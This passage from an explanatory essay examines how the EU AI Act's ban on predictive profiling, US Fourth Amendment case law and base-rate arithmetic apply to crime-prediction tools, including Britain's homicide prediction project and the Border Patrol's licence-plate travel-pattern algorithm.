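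Several kinds of prediction fall outside the ban. Police can forecast burglaries by district, but using a district's score to rate a resident counts as profiling that resident. The ban doesn't normally cover predictions about companies or minor administrative offences. It applies only to AI systems, so an officer could still add up points on a printed table like Burgess's.

The Act classes the tools that police may still use to predict offending as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The people overseeing a tool must understand its limits and be able to stop it. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about screening air passengers, the EU's top court required a person to review every automated match using objective criteria. Such criteria give an official something definite to check, which the Wisconsin warnings did not.

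Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding. Enforcement hadn't clarified the law either. By early 2026, about a year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

Britain is outside the EU, but one of its government projects is a useful test of the rule. In April 2025 Statewatch, which also obtained the OASys figures, reported that the Ministry of Justice was studying how to predict who would commit murder. The ministry first called this the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment.

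Statewatch's documents described data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including names, ethnicity, convictions and the age at which someone first came to police attention as a victim. They also described "health markers" covering mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability. Statewatch said the data included people with no convictions. The ministry denied this, said the project was for research only, and promised to publish a report.

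If that description is accurate, the project would probably not have breached Article 5(1)(d) even inside the EU, because the ban applies only to marketing a system, putting it into service or using it. If police used the model on real people, the rule would probably forbid them to pick out people without convictions because of a record of self-harm, which isn't a fact linked to any crime. For people with convictions, the answer is less clear. The Commission accepts past offences as relevant facts when officials consider early release or supervise someone in the community. But an old burglary conviction is directly linked only to that burglary, and it seems a stretch to treat it as a fact about a future murder.

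Murder is also so rare that even a good model would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged. Suppose that 100 of 500,000 people will kill someone, and a model flags 5,000 people, including half of the future killers. Only 50 of the 5,000, or 1 per cent, would kill anyone. A risk of 1 per cent might justify offering people drug treatment, but not locking them up.

### Suspicion of a particular person

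American police face no general ban on profiling by algorithm. The main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), officers have needed reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts rather than a hunch, to stop someone briefly to investigate a crime. In *United States v. Cortez* (1981), the Supreme Court required grounds for suspecting "the particular person stopped".

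Profiles can still be relevant. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), a drug agent had stopped a man at Atlanta airport partly because he had flown in from Fort Lauderdale early in the morning with little luggage. The Court found this insufficient because it was true of very many innocent travellers. But in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), it upheld the stop of a man who had paid $2,100 for plane tickets in $20 bills, seemed to be using a false name, and had flown about 20 hours to and from Miami to spend 48 hours there. His behaviour matched a profile of drug couriers, but the Court held that this didn't make the facts weaker evidence.

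Facts that are innocent on their own can together create reasonable suspicion if few innocent people share the combination. Whether a driver's route can create reasonable suspicion depends on how unusual it is.

### How the Border Patrol chooses drivers

The US Border Patrol has built a system for finding such routes. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a network of cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, that record number plates. The system stores the time and location of each reading, and an algorithm flags unusual journeys for an agent to inspect.

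The programme began about a decade ago and now reaches far beyond the border, to drivers around cities such as Chicago and Detroit. Agents have treated rental cars, back roads and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Tau and Burke couldn't establish how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, told them it used plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict policies and constitutional protections. Citing national security, it refused to give operational details.

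Smugglers, like murderers, are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million drivers are smuggling something, and an algorithm flags 90 per cent of the smugglers and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 smugglers and 9,990 other drivers, so about 92 per cent of the drivers it flagged would be innocent.

Missing data can mislead officers too. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) recounts Grace Knowles's description of being stopped in September 2025 on a road trip from New Orleans to Florida. The officer told her that her travel patterns were suspicious and that he had thought she was lying about New Orleans, because his system had no record of her car there. She had to produce a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. The officer apparently said he was part of the FBI, though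 Stanley thinks the Border Patrol programme may have been behind the stop.

In California, federal agencies have installed as many as 40 plate readers on state highways near the border, including one outside a casino. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer* (2026) reports a man's account that border agents asked his grandmother, a permanent resident, to explain her casino visits. Some local people suspect that the cameras prompted such encounters. Stanley also describes private systems, such as Flock's, that search for suspicious movements. Police once used plate readers mainly to find vehicles they already had a reason to look for, and he argues that these systems now create suspicion where there was none.

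The Commission's guidelines allow the older use of number plate records, which is to investigate people the police already suspect. In one of their examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in online chats about buying guns, and an AI system helps by analysing their number plate records. The Border Patrol instead starts with the records and uses them to pick out drivers. A European police force that flagged drivers this way, with no other facts about them, would probably be profiling them illegally. It might answer that a journey is "actual behaviour", but the exemption requires facts directly linked to a crime, and driving to a border town and back isn't such a fact.

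### From a match to a traffic stop

Police can often avoid having to show that a match amounts to reasonable suspicion by finding a traffic violation. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a stop is lawful if the officer has probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic law, even if the officer's real motive is different. Since nearly everyone breaks some traffic rule on a long drive, police can use a match to choose whom to stop and justify the stop with the violation.

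The case of Alek Schott, who lived in Houston, illustrates the process. In March 2022, Schott drove to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for work, stayed overnight about 80 miles from the border, and drove back. Border Patrol agents noticed the trip and asked the sheriff's office in Bexar County to stop him. The deputy, Joel Babb, belonged to a group chat in which federal agents and local police shared tips. He later testified that under Texas traffic law "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

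Babb stopped Schott for supposedly drifting out of his lane. According to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), Babb questioned Schott in the patrol car about his work and travel, then asked to search the truck. Schott refused. A dog handler arrived, and body camera footage shows the handler gesturing upwards before the dog put its paws on the truck. Officers treated this as an alert, searched the truck for 40 minutes and found nothing. Babb told Schott that this happened "nine times out of ten".

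A real traffic violation doesn't entitle police to do all of this. Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), officers can't prolong a traffic stop to wait for a dog unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. Drivers can waive this protection by consenting to a search, as Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo did in Kingsville, Texas, in February 2025. A police officer had stopped him, at the Border Patrol's request, for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The search turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and the employer spent an estimated $20,000 on legal fees.

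Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they hide the federal tip. Babb testified that he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its cameras. Loomis knew that he had a risk score and could correct the answers behind it, but a driver who knows only about the alleged speeding can't correct the information that led to the stop.

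### What courts have decided

On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable for violating Schott's rights. His own dashcam had shown that he didn't drift out of his lane. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict was based on evidence that the alleged traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that police are barred from using travel patterns to choose whom to stop. If Schott had drifted, *Whren* would have made the initial stop much easier to defend.

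Courts have ruled more clearly on whether police can detain someone because of innocent travel. Kathryn Vratil, a federal judge, ruled against the Kansas Highway Patrol's practice of detaining drivers with out-of-state plates to search for drugs, the ACLU of Kansas reports. Troopers had been ending traffic stops and then starting a new conversation, which the patrol called voluntary, in the hope of getting consent to search. An appeals court had already ruled in 2016 that a Kansas trooper couldn't base reasonable suspicion on a driver's out-of-state licence and other innocuous conduct.

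Judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to look up someone's movements. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld Norfolk, Virginia's warrantless use of more than 170 license plate readers. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced an appeal in the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk’s License Plate Reader* (2026). That October, Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reported that a judge had thrown out evidence after an Oklahoma deputy searched plate records without a warrant. The deputy had begun following a rental car only because it had California plates.

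### Why equal error rates don't make a stop lawful

If the algorithm in the earlier example flags 90 per cent of smugglers and 1 per cent of other drivers in every ethnic group, it satisfies equalized odds. But a deputy who stops a driver only because of a match still has to explain what made that driver suspicious, and equal treatment of ethnic groups doesn't explain that. Similarly, a European police force can't defend a terrorism score based on nationality and type of car by showing that its error rates are equal.

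A tool can also comply with the European ban and the American standard but fail the group tests, because both rules depend on what connects a person to a crime. A European judge could use a tool with COMPAS's unequal error rates at a detention hearing without breaching Article 5(1)(d), though laws against discrimination might still forbid it.

Accuracy is relevant to reasonable suspicion, but the Supreme Court hasn't said what probability is enough. If a better algorithm were right about 60 per cent of the drivers it flagged, police would have a much stronger argument that a match justified a stop. A driver could still reply, as Jones could in the prison yard, that the figure describes people who took similar routes and that nobody has any evidence about him.

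### Whether to ban such tools altogether

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a full ban. One argument for going further than Article 5(1)(d) is that the word "solely" leaves too much room for profiles to decide cases with some other evidence. Another is that forecasts about places also affect people. If police send more patrols to a district because of past arrests, its residents face more stops even if no system has scored them. The Commission acknowledges that using historical crime data may reinforce bias and overlook important individual circumstances.

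Supporters of plate readers say the devices help police find suspects and missing people and spot trafficking patterns. The Commission also thinks crime prediction can help police forces with few staff use their time better. Officers would have hunches even without an algorithm. A former Border Patrol official said agents had always guessed which vehicles smugglers were using and found a legal reason to stop them, and described the system as a more sophisticated version of this. In principle, an algorithm's guesses are easier to test than an agent's.

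The argument for a ban is strongest where police have no facts linking a person to a crime, because they would then be searching or arresting someone who has given them no reason to. It is weaker for bail and parole, where someone has to make a forecast anyway. A full ban would leave those forecasts to judges and parole boards, and judges did worse than an algorithm in the New York simulation.

The Border Patrol's secrecy makes its programme harder to defend. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful case based on travel patterns alone. The agency could help show whether the patterns work by publishing how many drivers it flagged in a year, how many of those drivers police stopped and searched, and how many were carrying anything illegal.
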